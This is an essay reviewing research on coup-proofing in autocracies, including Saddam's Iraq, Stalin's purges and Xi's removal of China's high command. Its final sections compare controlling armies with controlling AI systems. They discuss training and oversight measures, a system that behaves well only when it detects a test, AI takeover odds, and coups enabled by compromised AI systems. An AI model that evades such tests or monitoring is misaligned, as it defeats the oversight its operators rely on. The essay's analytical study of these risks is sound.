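Iraq had other advantages in 1988 besides better organisation. Its forces used chemical weapons, eight years of war had exhausted Iran, and Iraq had more and better arms. But it had been better armed for years without winning, so weapons alone can't explain why its army improved when it did. The Guard's success at Basra in early 1987 also came before Iran's strength finally collapsed. Saddam's reforms probably contributed a good deal to the victories, though nobody can say how much of the result they account for.

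Saddam made these changes almost six years after he invaded Iran, when Iranian troops had already been attacking inside Iraq for four years. By the estimate McMahon uses, the whole war killed between 500,000 and a million people, at least 100,000 of them Iraqis. An autocrat who moved as slowly in an AI race would keep his precautions for years despite being visibly at a disadvantage.

### What Saddam kept

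Saddam kept his protection against a coup even when he thought he might lose the war. He concentrated the reforms in the Republican Guard, whose members had the most to lose if he fell, and remained far more careful with the regular army. The distinction was not absolute, since the regular VII Corps also played a large part in retaking Faw. Saddam gave operational control of the rebuilt forces to his cousin Adnan Khayrallah, the defence minister.

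Saddam created the Special Republican Guard as a safeguard against the Republican Guard. McMahon dates it to the Republican Guard's wartime expansion, several years earlier than Quinlivan does. If McMahon is right, Saddam added this protection while he was relaxing the old controls.

McMahon explains these choices by treating a servant's willingness and ability to rebel as substitutes. A ruler who is confident that certain soldiers won't want to overthrow him has less need to limit what they can do. On this view, Saddam in 1986 gave more power to people whose loyalty he had already secured, and recruited more of them, rather than trading loyalty for competence. He could not treat the whole army like the Guard because he trusted too few people.

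McMahon therefore objects to the usual comparison between coup-proofed armies and the armies of states that face no danger of a coup. He likens it to judging a medicine by comparing sick patients who take it with healthy people who don't. The better comparison is with what a frightened ruler would do if he had no loyal group to appoint, which would probably be to restrict everyone. By that standard, choosing officers for their political ties may improve an army. The Guard's record against Iran supports him, but the Guard also had better equipment and more training than the regular army, so its record does not isolate the effect of political selection.

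Talmadge and McMahon disagree about what happened after the war. Talmadge argues that Saddam changed his policies again once Iran was no longer the main danger, which helps explain why Iraq's army fought badly in 1991 and 2003. McMahon and the political scientist Branislav Slantchev argue in a chapter that a ruler always wants the ablest generals he can find. By their reasoning, Saddam lacked a good test of ability until the war, and he would have kept the generals who passed it.

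McMahon and Slantchev tried to trace what became of 27 members of the Iraqi high command of 1987 and 1988. Nineteen kept their posts or were promoted, two retired, and two died, one of them in combat. The other four could not be traced. Even if Saddam purged all four, he kept about three-quarters of those still alive. This is strong evidence against the view that he removed his successful commanders wholesale.

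It is weaker evidence that Saddam still trusted them, because a ruler can keep able men in office while taking away their control over troops. All four of the missing men had commanded army corps, as had one of the two who retired, Maher Abd al-Rashid. Saddam forced out Abd al-Rashid, who had led the VII Corps, even though his daughter was married to Saddam's son Qusay, and recalled him only when a revolt broke out in 1991. The promotions seem to include that of a naval commander who became minister of agriculture, a post with no military command. Khazraji was still chief of staff when the Guard invaded Kuwait, and he later said it did so without his knowledge.

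Iran's leaders responded differently to the same war. They distrusted the regular army they had inherited, which the United States had trained under the Shah, and had set up the Revolutionary Guard as a parallel force. Talmadge finds that the regular units fought noticeably better in the first battles, but the clerics credited the revolutionary forces with Iran's early successes and never properly integrated the two. Iran had about three times Iraq's population but could not make full use of that advantage. A serious external threat doesn't guarantee that a regime will correct its army's weaknesses, especially if it has won battles and misunderstood why.

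### Stalin's purge and its reversal

In June 1937 a secret Soviet military court condemned Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, a leading advocate of mobile warfare, and seven other commanders on false charges of treason. All eight were executed by the next day. Over the following two years Stalin killed two more of the country's five marshals and dismissed more than 34,000 officers, many of whom went to prison or were shot. He also gave political commissars a share in command by requiring their signatures on officers' orders.

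Germany was rearming throughout this period, so Stalin damaged his army while the external threat was growing. He seems to have reasoned that disloyal officers would be most dangerous during a war, so he should remove them before one began. This complicates the idea that rivalry reduces a ruler's demand for control. A foreign enemy makes a ruler more dependent on able officers but also gives him a new reason to suspect them, since they might conspire with that enemy.

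The damage became clear when the Red Army attacked Finland in November 1939. It had far more men and tanks than the Finns, but lost around 127,000 dead and missing before Finland made peace in March 1940. Talmadge cites it as an army that fought very poorly and still won. Stalin then replaced his defence minister, and in August 1940 he ended the commissars' share in command. By 1940 the army had taken back about a third of the officers it had dismissed. One of them was Konstantin Rokossovsky, who had spent more than two years in prison and later commanded an army group at Stalingrad.

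These changes had little time to take effect before Germany invaded in June 1941. Stalin first responded by tightening control again. In July he restored the commissars' powers and ordered the execution of Dmitry Pavlov, who had commanded the front where the Germans broke through. He abolished joint command for good only in October 1942, after sixteen months of enormous losses, with German troops fighting inside Stalingrad. By then he was leaving more of the planning to professional soldiers such as Georgy Zhukov and Aleksandr Vasilevsky, who prepared the counter-offensive that surrounded the Germans there.

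Stalin kept secret police departments inside the army throughout the war. In 1946 he sent Zhukov, by then the country's most famous soldier, to run a provincial military district. But the reversal was milder than the prewar purge, because he did not return to killing officers on the scale of 1937 and the army kept much of what it had learned.

Saddam ruled a country whose officers had repeatedly overthrown governments, but historians have found no good evidence of a military plot against Stalin in 1937. Stalin may have done enormous damage to his army to protect himself from a danger that did not exist. Rulers act on the dangers they perceive, so an autocrat might sacrifice a lot for control over AI without having measured the risk, or refuse to sacrifice anything because he has failed to notice it.

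### How China's leaders choose generals

Wars and purges are rare, and the rulers who changed course during one may not be typical. In *How the Party Commands the Gun*, Mattingly (2022) looks for the same choice in ordinary personnel decisions. He collected career data on 1,231 senior officers in China's People's Liberation Army, covering more than 10,000 appointments. His main tests cover 674 officers who served as deputy commander, deputy commissar or higher in a military region or its equivalent between 1978 and 2019.

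Mattingly cannot observe loyalty directly, so he measures it by career ties. An officer counts as tied to a leader if he served in a military region while the future leader held a civilian post there that involved contact with the army. For example, Xi Jinping was governor of Fujian province in 2000, when it was planning to halve its government workforce. He promised local commanders that the province's defence forces would be spared. Years later, as head of the armed forces, he promoted an officer from the regional command who had dealt with him at the time. Mattingly treats a college or military academy education and combat experience as signs of professionalism.

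Both loyalty and professionalism helped an officer's career. A tie to one of the country's top leaders was associated with a 19-percentage-point increase in his chance of becoming a full member of the party's Central Committee, a body of about 200 people, roughly a fifth of them from the army. Education was associated with an increase of 13 points and combat experience with one of about 31. When Mattingly adjusted for age, decade and other differences between officers, these increases fell to about 15, 9 and 24 points. In normal times, then, the party seems able to find generals who are both loyal and professional.

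The mix of generals on China's Central Committee changed with the kind of threat its leaders faced. Mattingly identifies two periods of domestic threat, around the student protests and leadership splits of 1986 to 1989 and around the fall of the politician Bo Xilai in 2012. In those periods, 39 per cent of the generals on the committee had ties to a top leader, compared with 21 per cent at other times. His period of foreign threat is the late 1990s, after China and the United States had confronted each other over Taiwan. In that period, 23 per cent of the generals on the committee had fought in Vietnam, compared with 6 per cent at other times.

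Mattingly's study is the best quantitative evidence that the same regime changes what it wants from its officers as its enemies change. It also suggests that leaders can respond to a foreign rival before suffering a defeat. But the main result on foreign threat rests on a single period. Officers who fought in Vietnam as young men in 1979 would have reached the age for senior posts around the time of the Taiwan crisis, so some of the rise in their promotions may reflect their age rather than the crisis. The result is stronger, however, when Mattingly also counts the war with Vietnam as a period of foreign threat.

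Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced the published study's main results from Mattingly's data, but the finding on domestic threat did not hold up when they measured threats with a different data source. In *Response to Jetter and Swasito*, Mattingly questions the quality of that source and argues that judging a period's threats requires knowledge of the country, though he accepts that threats are hard to measure. *The asymmetric trade-off in Chinese officer promotion*, a replication that appears to be machine-written and deserves less weight, finds instead that the loyalty result is robust and the combat experience result is fragile.

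Mattingly's theory also doesn't predict what a leader would do when facing serious domestic and foreign threats together, which is the case that matters most here. He thinks the response would depend on which threat the leader considered more dangerous to his own survival. He also thinks China had no clear period of combined threats in the years he studied.

### The removal of China's high command

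Xi has since removed most of the army's top leadership while China's rivalry with the United States has continued. In October 2025 the defence ministry announced the expulsion of nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces for the party. In January 2026 the authorities announced that they were investigating the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. The party's leaders expelled both men on 21 September.

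According to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), an Associated Press report of 29 October, the commission's only remaining member apart from Xi was General Zhang Shengmin, who oversees discipline inside the army. The removals reach well below that level. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, examined 43 generals and admirals whom an official American report lists as purged since July 2023. Twenty-nine had been senior operational commanders, including two former heads of the command that would lead an attack on Taiwan.

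One interpretation is that Xi is giving up military strength to secure loyalty. The official charges support it. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), investigators found that the two generals had formed "self-serving cliques" and been disloyal and dishonest to the party. The army's newspaper said their removal had eliminated a political danger, according to The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026). RAND (2025) had argued that the Chinese military exists mainly to uphold party rule and only secondarily to prepare for war.

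Zhang's career makes this interpretation more plausible. He had fought in the 1979 war with Vietnam, and Liu had taken part in the border fighting of the 1980s. Few serving Chinese generals have combat experience. Zhang was also a close ally of Xi (The Straits Times, *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*, 2026). He therefore had both qualities that Mattingly found to help a general's career, but they did not protect him.

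The other interpretation is that Xi is trying to make the army fight better. Investigators also accused the two men of taking huge bribes to help officers win promotion. An army that sells promotions will give commands to people who can pay, whether or not they can lead troops. Xinhua reported the leadership's claim that the campaign had given the army "greater cohesion and combat effectiveness". A government would say this whatever its motives, but the argument is reasonable, and corruption can ruin an army as thoroughly as coup-proofing can.

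The two motives are hard to separate, because an officer who buys his post from a patron may be both incompetent and loyal to the wrong person. Xi's choice of replacements would be better evidence than the charges. By August 2026 he had put newly promoted full generals in some key commands, while acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). If the new commanders are skilled officers with few ties to Xi, the case for readiness will be stronger.

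Under either interpretation, Xi has accepted a weaker military in the meantime, despite China's rivalry with the strongest military power in the world. According to the War on the Rocks analysis, if war broke out at once, "there would be no high command to lead it". This suggests that competition short of war leaves a ruler considerable freedom to weaken his own forces. It does not prove that Xi puts loyalty ahead of the rivalry, since he may have acted now because he expects no war in the next few years.

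### Why the changes waited for defeat

Saddam and Stalin both changed their military policies after their armies did badly in battle, although the foreign danger had been clear for years. This fits Talmadge's expectation that such changes are slow and partial.

The delay may be rational. Mattingly cites figures from Barbara Geddes and her colleagues showing that coups caused 35 per cent of the collapses of autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Popular revolts caused another 25 per cent, and foreign powers caused fewer than one in twenty. These figures understate the danger of losing a war, because defeat can also provoke a coup or revolt, and autocrats who lose wars are more likely to fall. Even so, a ruler is usually right to fear his own officers more than a foreign army.

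Poor information also contributes, because a ruler who limits exercises and punishes bad news has few ways to learn how weak his army has become. Saddam believed that good party members made good commanders until terrible losses in a war gave him contrary evidence he could neither avoid nor easily misread.

In an AI race, an autocrat might learn earlier that his own systems were worse, without having to lose a war. Companies and governments publish results on tests that compare models, and he can try a foreign system himself. It is less certain that he would act on what he learned. Xi has had ample warning of American military strength, and Stalin had years to watch Germany rearm. Saddam changed his mind because he faced losing power to Iran, and a poor test result for a chatbot carries no such threat. An autocrat might react more strongly if he believed that a rival's lead in AI would soon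 let it disarm or overthrow him.

Both dictators also had time to recover from their mistakes. The Soviet Union could give up huge territories and keep fighting, and Iraq had foreign money and weapons to sustain it through six years of stalemate. South Vietnam had no such time in 1975, when its army collapsed within weeks. If a lead in AI became decisive quickly, a cautious ruler might lose before he learned to relax his controls. A ruler who foresaw this might relax them much earlier than Saddam did.

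The way Saddam relaxed his coup-proofing measures is perhaps the most useful guide to what an autocrat would do under pressure. He gave better training and more authority to the troops he trusted most, kept the rest under tighter control, and built another force to watch the trusted troops. An autocrat in an AI race might similarly give more freedom to the systems he considered most reliable, or use them only where they could not threaten him, while adding new monitoring. That would still be dangerous if he misjudged which systems were reliable.

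These cases cannot show how often a growing external threat leads rulers to relax their precautions. Saddam and Stalin are well known partly because they changed course and survived, and Iran's clerics faced the same war as Saddam but did not reform in the same way. A general conclusion would require evidence from many more countries and wars.

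## Statistics across many countries and wars

Statistics on many countries can show whether armies usually fight worse when their rulers guard against coups, and whether these precautions keep the rulers in power. Researchers first have to measure both the precautions and how well the armies fight, and much of their disagreement comes from measuring them differently.

### Divided armies and their losses

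In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) tested whether coup-proofing makes armies less effective in battle. They expected it to weaken soldiers' leadership and initiative and make different units harder to coordinate. Because a badly run army can still beat a worse one, they compared each country's coup-proofing with its opponent's.

Their measure of coup-proofing is the effective number of ground forces in a country. It accounts for each force's size, because a plain count would give a palace guard of 5,000 the same weight as an army of 200,000. The measure equals one divided by the sum of each force's squared share of the country's ground troops. A country with one army scores 1, and a country with two equal armies scores 2. If the regular army has three-quarters of the troops and a parallel force has the rest, the score is 1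 ÷ (0.75² + 0.25²), or 1.6.

*Coup-proofing and civil war* (Sudduth 2016) summarises a study that measured effectiveness by the loss-exchange ratio, the number of soldiers a side loses for each enemy soldier it kills. The study found that the more an attacker had coup-proofed relative to the defender, the more of its own soldiers died for each defender they killed.

This supports the premise that rulers give up military effectiveness for safety, but it doesn't quantify the trade-off. A ruler considering a parallel force would want to know how many more soldiers he would lose in a war for each percentage point the force took off his risk of a coup. Pilster and Böhmelt relate losses to the structure of the army, not to the risk of a coup.

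The loss-exchange ratio separates skill from numbers better than a record of victories does. The Soviet Union, for example, beat Finland in 1940 despite losing more than five soldiers for every Finn. But the ratio also depends on weapons and on the enemy's tactics. The American ratio in the 1991 Gulf War was below 0.03, and differences in how the two armies promoted officers could not explain all of that. McMahon notes that Iran often sent militiamen against Iraqi positions in mass frontal assaults, which would have made the Iraqi army look better than it was. Casualty figures are also often unreliable, especially when several countries fight on one side and nobody records who killed whom. Pilster and Böhmelt took all of theirs from a single reference work.

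Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, studied which states win wars. They built a new dataset on relations between governments and their armies in wartime, because the common shortcut of counting recent coups can mislead badly. For example, it treats the United States and Iraq as equivalent when they fought in 1991, although the United States had avoided coups because of a strong norm against military interference in politics and Iraq because of Saddam's purges. Narang and Talmadge found that states were substantially less likely to win if their regimes practised coup-proofing or their armies had a significant role in internal affairs, even after adjusting for regime type and material strength.

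The two studies use different measures of coup-proofing and performance but reach the same conclusion, so a quirk of one dataset probably doesn't explain it. Both are limited because wars between states are rare and the same countries often fight them. Israel fought Egypt, Syria or both in 1967, 1969–70, 1973 and 1982. Some of the apparent harm from coup-proofing may therefore come from other differences between Israel's army and its neighbours' armies.

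A single score for a whole country also hides differences within its army, like those between Iraq's Republican Guard and its regular troops. Another difference is that government troops tend to fight less well the farther they are from the capital. *Capital gains* (2026) examines how counterbalancing with parallel forces changes that pattern.

### Making up for a weak army

A ruler who weakens his army can look for other protection against foreign enemies. In a study that Sudduth reviews, McMahon, Cameron Brown and Christopher Fariss argue that leaders with coup-proofed armies respond to external threats by seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and by forming alliances, which lets them keep their precautions against a coup.

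These substitutes are attractive because they add little to an officer's ability to seize power. McMahon observes that some kinds of military strength are much more useful in a coup than others. Infantry and tanks can capture either a palace or a foreign town. Submarines and fighter jets are usually less helpful, although Chile's air force and navy took part in the 1973 coup. Chemical or nuclear weapons may deter a foreign army, but plotters would find it hard to use them in a coup.

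Brown, Fariss and McMahon tested the argument with data on countries around the world from 1970 to 2001. One of their measures of coup-proofing was the effective number of ground forces. They examined whether states with more divided armies were more likely to pursue or possess these weapons and whether they had more allies, adjusting for the threats each state faced. A state left the analysis of weapons pursuit once it had the weapons, and could return if it gave them up, as South Africa did with its nuclear arsenal. The results supported both predictions.

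The finding about alliances may have another explanation. The political scientist Hillel Frisch had earlier argued that states with a powerful patron, especially the United States, can risk dividing their armies. In that case the alliance comes first and makes the coup-proofing possible. South Vietnam's rulers and Bashar al-Asad, who relied on foreign help, seem to fit this account at least as well. The evidence on weapons is probably incomplete, because states hide their programmes. These gaps are more likely to mask a real relationship than to create a false one, provided that coup-proofed states are no easier to catch than others.

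Substitution reduces what a ruler loses by keeping his army weak. He may also suffer less from a defeat than his country does. Sudduth cites research by Jessica Weeks suggesting that leaders of coup-proofed regimes face few consequences at home for losing a war, because their officers are unable to punish them.

An autocrat who accepted weaker AI in exchange for control might rely on nuclear weapons or a stronger ally to deter rivals with better systems. He might then feel less pressure to drop his precautions. This would work only as long as his rivals' AI could not overcome those defences.

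### Fewer attempts or fewer successes

A ruler's risk of losing power in a coup depends on how likely an attempt is and how likely it is to succeed. About half of coup attempts worldwide succeed. Suppose a ruler's officers have a 10 per cent chance of attempting a coup in any year. At that success rate, his risk of losing power to a coup is 5 per cent a year, or about 40 per cent over ten years. If a parallel force reduces the success rate to 30 per cent, the ten-year risk falls to about 26 per cent. But if officers resent the new force so much that the yearly chance of an attempt rises to 15 per cent, the ten-year risk goes back up to about 37 per cent.

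De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined new data on states' security forces with sixteen case studies and found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed. De Bruin concludes that it works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist the coup. The usual explanation is that plotters struggle to coordinate several separate forces.

In the Hamilton College interview *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin said that counterbalancing doesn't deter officers from attempting coups. It can even provoke them to try by causing resentment in the regular army, and it raises the risk that a coup will turn into a civil war. Soldiers who resist a coup often save the ruler, but they also make it possible for both sides to keep fighting.

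Other researchers have found that some precautions do reduce coup attempts. In *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, Powell (2012) used a global sample from 1961 to 2000 and concluded that both structural obstacles and generous funding deter coups. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) studied the subject again with data for 1975 to 1999. The table compares the findings on structural obstacles, using the summaries by Sudduth and by Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing*.

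| Study | Precaution | Number of attempts | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell (2012) | More paramilitary troops relative to the regular army | Lower | Lower |
| Powell (2012) | Higher effective number of ground forces | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) | Higher effective number of ground forces | Lower up to about two equal forces, then higher | No clear effect |
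| De Bruin | Security forces that counterbalance the military | No reduction found | Lower |

The results differ partly because the measures differ. A large paramilitary force may take its orders from the army, in which case it would do little to check the generals. De Bruin's data record which forces are independent of military command, and those are closer to what a ruler needs.

The success rate can mislead even when the data are good. Officers who expect to fail usually don't try, so researchers see outcomes only for coups that somebody thought worth attempting. If a precaution deterred all the hopeless plots, a larger share of the remaining ones might succeed, even though the ruler would be safer. To deal with this problem, Powell used a selection model, which estimates the decision to attempt a coup together with its outcome. The method helps only if the researcher has identified the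 main influences on that decision.

Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing* reaches a more sceptical conclusion from coups in the Middle East and North Africa between 1950 and 2013. The number of coups fell over time, but individual rulers, even in coup-proofed regimes, still faced the risk throughout their time in office. Albrecht argues that coup-proofing stops one coup from leading to another and gives a ruler more time, but doesn't make officers much less inclined to move against him. Plotters tend to act either just after power has changed hands or when a ruler has stayed so long that he becomes a lame duck, as Hosni Mubarak had when his officers removed him after almost thirty years in power.

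Albrecht's findings cover much of the region that Quinlivan studied and make the long survival of the Asads and Saddam look more exceptional. They also make the bargain worse for rulers, since a ruler who never becomes safe has to keep making sacrifices for protection.

The best precaution also depends on who the plotters are. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) used data from the same region on public spending, officers' salaries and the rank of the people who attempted coups. They argue that elite officers and lower-ranking combat officers have different motives and opportunities, so a ruler can't expect counterbalancing or a larger defence budget to work equally well against both. For example, a colonel may have only his own unit and must hope that others join him, while a general may be able to call on several.

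Protection against a coup can also expose a ruler to rebels. Powell (2017) examined authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011 and found that heavy coup-proofing was associated with a considerably higher likelihood of civil war, but only where the risk of a coup was high. Powell's explanation is that coup-proofed states often have strong, well-trained units, but a ruler who fears his officers hesitates to send those units away. This resembles Thieu's recall of the airborne troops to Saigon. The same precautions can therefore harm one ruler much more than another. Philip Roessler's research on sub-Saharan Africa, which Sudduth also reviews, found a similar tradeoff, in which rulers who excluded rival ethnic groups from government faced fewer coup attempts but more rebellions.

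In *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (2016), Talmadge and Piplani found that coup risk declines during prolonged wars between states, and they argue that such wars close off many of the ways in which elites plot and carry out coups. During civil wars, by contrast, Curtis Bell and Sudduth found more coup attempts, though fewer of those attempts succeeded. Saddam may therefore have loosened his controls late in the war with Iran both because he needed his officers more and because they had become less dangerous. An AI race between states at peace would not necessarily reassure a ruler in the same way.

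### McMahon's sick patients

McMahon objects that the usual comparison is like judging a medicine by comparing treated patients with healthy people. This objection is most serious for statistics covering many countries. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, for example, argue that dictatorships fight less effectively because their rulers need officers who pose no political threat. But a democracy's army might outperform a dictator's even if choosing loyal officers had made the dictator's army better.

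The measured effect of choosing loyal officers depends on which armies are compared. Suppose a state with no danger of a coup has an army with a fighting power of 100. A ruler who fears a coup and trusts none of his officers forbids large exercises and makes every decision himself, which leaves his army at 40. Another ruler, equally frightened, appoints officers from a group that depends on him, so he can allow more training and delegate more decisions, and his army reaches 60. Choosing loyal officers seems to reduce fighting power by 40 points when his army is compared with the safe state's, but it adds 20 points when his army is compared with the other frightened ruler's.

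Researchers can adjust for differences between safe and endangered states, but McMahon points out that this may not be enough. Coup-proofing may affect the two groups differently, as a medicine can affect sick and healthy people differently, and its effect on one group would then be a poor guide to its effect on the other.

He also disputes the assumption that a ruler must choose between loyal officers and able ones. The groups a regime favours often get better schooling and health care, so their members may be better qualified than other recruits as well as more loyal. This is plausible for a regime that has been in power for some time, but less so just after a revolution, when the new rulers may mostly trust people whom the old regime kept out of the universities.

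The objection is weaker against Pilster and Böhmelt than it first appears. They measure how divided the ground forces are, which limits what officers can do. McMahon agrees that such divisions reduce fighting power and cites their study as evidence. He defends a different practice, choosing officers for their loyalty. The two positions would conflict only if choosing loyal officers and dividing the army always went together.

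Powell's 2017 study comes closer to the comparison McMahon wants. Among regimes at high risk of a coup, it compares those that coup-proofed heavily with those that did so less. The heavily coup-proofed regimes still did worse, but the study measured civil war rather than performance in battle. Rulers with the most dangerous officers may also have coup-proofed most heavily, so the two groups probably did not face the same risk of a coup.

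McMahon's argument shows that some methods of control can increase the strength a ruler dares to use, although fear of a coup can still weaken his army. In the example, the second ruler's army is 40 points weaker than the safe state's. If control worked the same way for AI, an autocrat who could reliably make a system obedient might lift other restrictions on it, so spending on that kind of control could make his AI more useful to him.

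### Selection and measurement

Researchers cannot assign coup-proofing at random, so their estimates of its effect can be biased by when rulers adopt it. Jin cites several studies in which leaders coup-proof as the risk of a coup rises, and others in which they wait until the risk is low, since dividing or purging an army can provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. If rulers act when they are in danger, the precautions will coincide with many coup attempts and look useless, or even harmful. If they wait until they are secure, the precautions will seem to have produced safety that already existed. De Bruin's finding that counterbalancing doesn't deter attempts could partly reflect the first kind of bias.

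*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators manage to divide their forces after a failed coup despite the risk of retaliation. It builds on research showing that timing is essential. A failed coup could give a ruler his best chance to divide his forces, because it exposes the plotters and gives him a reason to arrest them. But if he creates a parallel force in the same months, it is hard to tell whether the new force or the arrests kept him safe afterwards.

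Scholars also disagree about what coup-proofing is. Some include generous military budgets, which may make officers less willing to rebel. Sudduth excludes them because money also makes an army more capable of a coup, and several studies find that better-funded militaries succeed more often when they try. Jin treats cuts in military spending as a sign of coup-proofing. The same budget increase can therefore count as more coup-proofing in one study and less in another.

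Many of the figures on forces come from the *Military Balance*, an annual survey by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Sudduth reports concerns that the survey contains errors and that its country experts apply different definitions. Pilster and Böhmelt's measure still tends to be high in states with a high risk of coups, which suggests that it has some validity. But it does not show whether a ruler promotes cowards or bans exercises, and rulers have good reason to conceal both. McMahon studied differences within Iraq partly because this secrecy makes countries so hard to compare.

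Jin combines several indicators for 76 countries from 1965 to 2005, including the number of security forces, purges, cuts in military spending, and whether civilians hold cabinet posts such as defence and the interior. Some indicators may be better measures of coup-proofing than others, just as some exam questions are better measures of a pupil's ability. The statistical method estimates how well each indicator measures a country's overall level of coup-proofing, and how uncertain that level is. The overall score is more informative than a count of armies, but it cannot show which precaution caused the damage, and McMahon's argument depends on distinguishing between the precautions.

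There is good evidence that states which coup-proof heavily tend to fight worse than their opponents, and that counterbalancing makes coups harder to complete. It is much less clear how much of the poor fighting is due to coup-proofing, or whether coup-proofing discourages officers from attempting coups. Without better estimates of both, nobody can calculate how much fighting power a typical ruler gives up for a given amount of safety.

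## How far an AI system resembles an army

Because a coup needs soldiers who are both willing and able to overthrow the ruler, McMahon treats making soldiers loyal and restricting what they can do as substitutes. McMahon thinks most rulers who fear a coup can make their soldiers more loyal but can't guarantee their loyalty, so they have to keep some restrictions.

Suppose a ruler will accept a 5 per cent chance of losing power to his army. If there is a 20 per cent chance that his officers will turn against him, he must keep their chance of success down to 25 per cent. If he finds officers with only a 10 per cent chance of turning, he can let their chance of success rise to 50 per cent, which gives him a stronger army at the same risk. These numbers are illustrative, and McMahon does not claim that the trade-off between the two chances has a fixed rate. The two also affect each other, since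 officers who expect to succeed are more likely to try.

McMahon wrote about soldiers, so applying his distinction to AI is an inference. An officer's willingness corresponds to an AI system's tendency to act against the people in charge, and his ability corresponds to what the system could accomplish if it did. Training mainly changes the tendency. Limits on the system's access, autonomy or computing power reduce what it could accomplish. In the table, the measures for soldiers come from McMahon, and the rest is a suggested match.

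| Measure for soldiers | Closest measure for an AI system | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint men who benefit from the regime | Train the system to obey the ruler | Small, if the training works |
| Hold back money, equipment and training | Use a smaller model or less computing power | Lower capability |
| Split the army into separate forces | Split the work among separate models | Slower work, poor coordination |
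| Make units wait for orders from above | Require a person to approve the system's actions | Delay |

Waiting for approval slows soldiers and software in much the same way. In the 1991 Gulf War, Saudi units took their first planned objectives and then slowed considerably, because their commanders had to refer decisions to superiors far from the front. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a similar problem in automated surveillance. If a government lets the software act on its own, even a small error rate produces thousands of false alarms across a country. If officials have to check every alert, the alerts pile up and the government loses the speed that made AI attractive.

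The comparison between divided armies and divided AI also has some support. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he would rather have many small models working separately on parts of a problem than a few very intelligent ones. It would be harder for a small model with a narrow task to create something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, alongside its assigned work. Shulman accepted that the work would go more slowly.

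### Making officers and AI systems obedient

A ruler can't easily tell which officers are loyal, because the disloyal ones pretend to be loyal. McMahon explains that rulers therefore judge people by the groups they belong to, and favour groups that would lose their privileges if the regime fell. South Africa's apartheid government, for example, admitted non-white men to the armed forces but reserved combat roles for whites.

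An AI system has no privileges to lose, and a ruler can't frighten it the way he can frighten an officer. After German officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, the regime arrested about 7,000 people, of whom at least 150 were executed or killed themselves. The prospect of such punishment deters many would-be plotters. The historian Yuval Noah Harari points out in *Nexus* that fear and punishment don't work on bots, according to SuperSummary's guide to the book.

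Training could more than make up for this. Developers train a model by repeatedly rating its outputs and slightly adjusting its internal numbers to make highly rated outputs more likely. Shulman compared this with the case of a communist spy in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The spy had to do useful work to keep his job, but nobody could rewire his brain a little each time he helped or hindered the project. A hostile AI system would have to keep producing whatever its evaluators rated best, including good plans for stopping AI systems from rebelling. Shulman thinks no human conspiracy has ever faced such a difficult task.

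Developers can also test an AI system in ways that no ruler can test a general. In one of Shulman's examples, they train a model to break into an isolated computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. If the banana appears, they know that their defences failed, even if they can't work out how the model did it. They can then improve the defences and run the test again. A ruler couldn't keep testing his officers with fake coups, because they would soon stop believing the coups were real.

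These methods could fail if a system can tell a test from a real opportunity, since it might then obey only during tests. Shulman thought developers had a reasonable chance of preventing this, but he still put the probability of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five. Training is a much stronger form of control than choosing officers from the right tribe, but a ruler may find it harder to know whether it has worked, because he has a lifetime of experience judging people and very little judging AI systems.

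Copying creates another difference between soldiers and AI. Coup plotters have to win over other soldiers or at least persuade them not to resist. Tom Davidson, of the think tank Forethought, described how they do this in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. He drew on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, which argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. A tenth of the army can take power if the rest believe that everyone else has accepted the coup.

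Copies of a single AI model might not need persuading to act against the ruler. If a flaw led one copy to do so, others in the same situation would probably do the same. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a related risk from sabotage, since an entire AI workforce could come from a few compromised systems and weapons designed with the same AI could share the same security holes.

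Human armies give a ruler some protection because soldiers' loyalties differ. De Bruin found that parallel forces defeat coups mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. To get the same protection from AI, a ruler would need systems from separate developers, trained to actively resist a takeover. Davidson notes that 10 per cent of the systems could stage a coup if the other 90 per cent did nothing.

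### Keeping the best systems for the palace

Quinlivan found that coup-proofed regimes often had good units but used them badly, keeping them near the capital and sending them to the front late. An autocrat could do the same with AI. He might let his bodyguards, secret police and closest advisers use the strongest model and give the regular army and the ministries a weaker one. The safety tax would then take the form of restricted use. Tests comparing his country's best model with a rival's would show no difference, even though the rival was getting far more benefit from its own.

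Forethought describes this kind of hoarding as a danger to democracies. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Company bosses or heads of state could demand the most powerful systems for themselves on security grounds, then use that advantage to seize power. An autocrat might see the same arrangement as a way to keep power.

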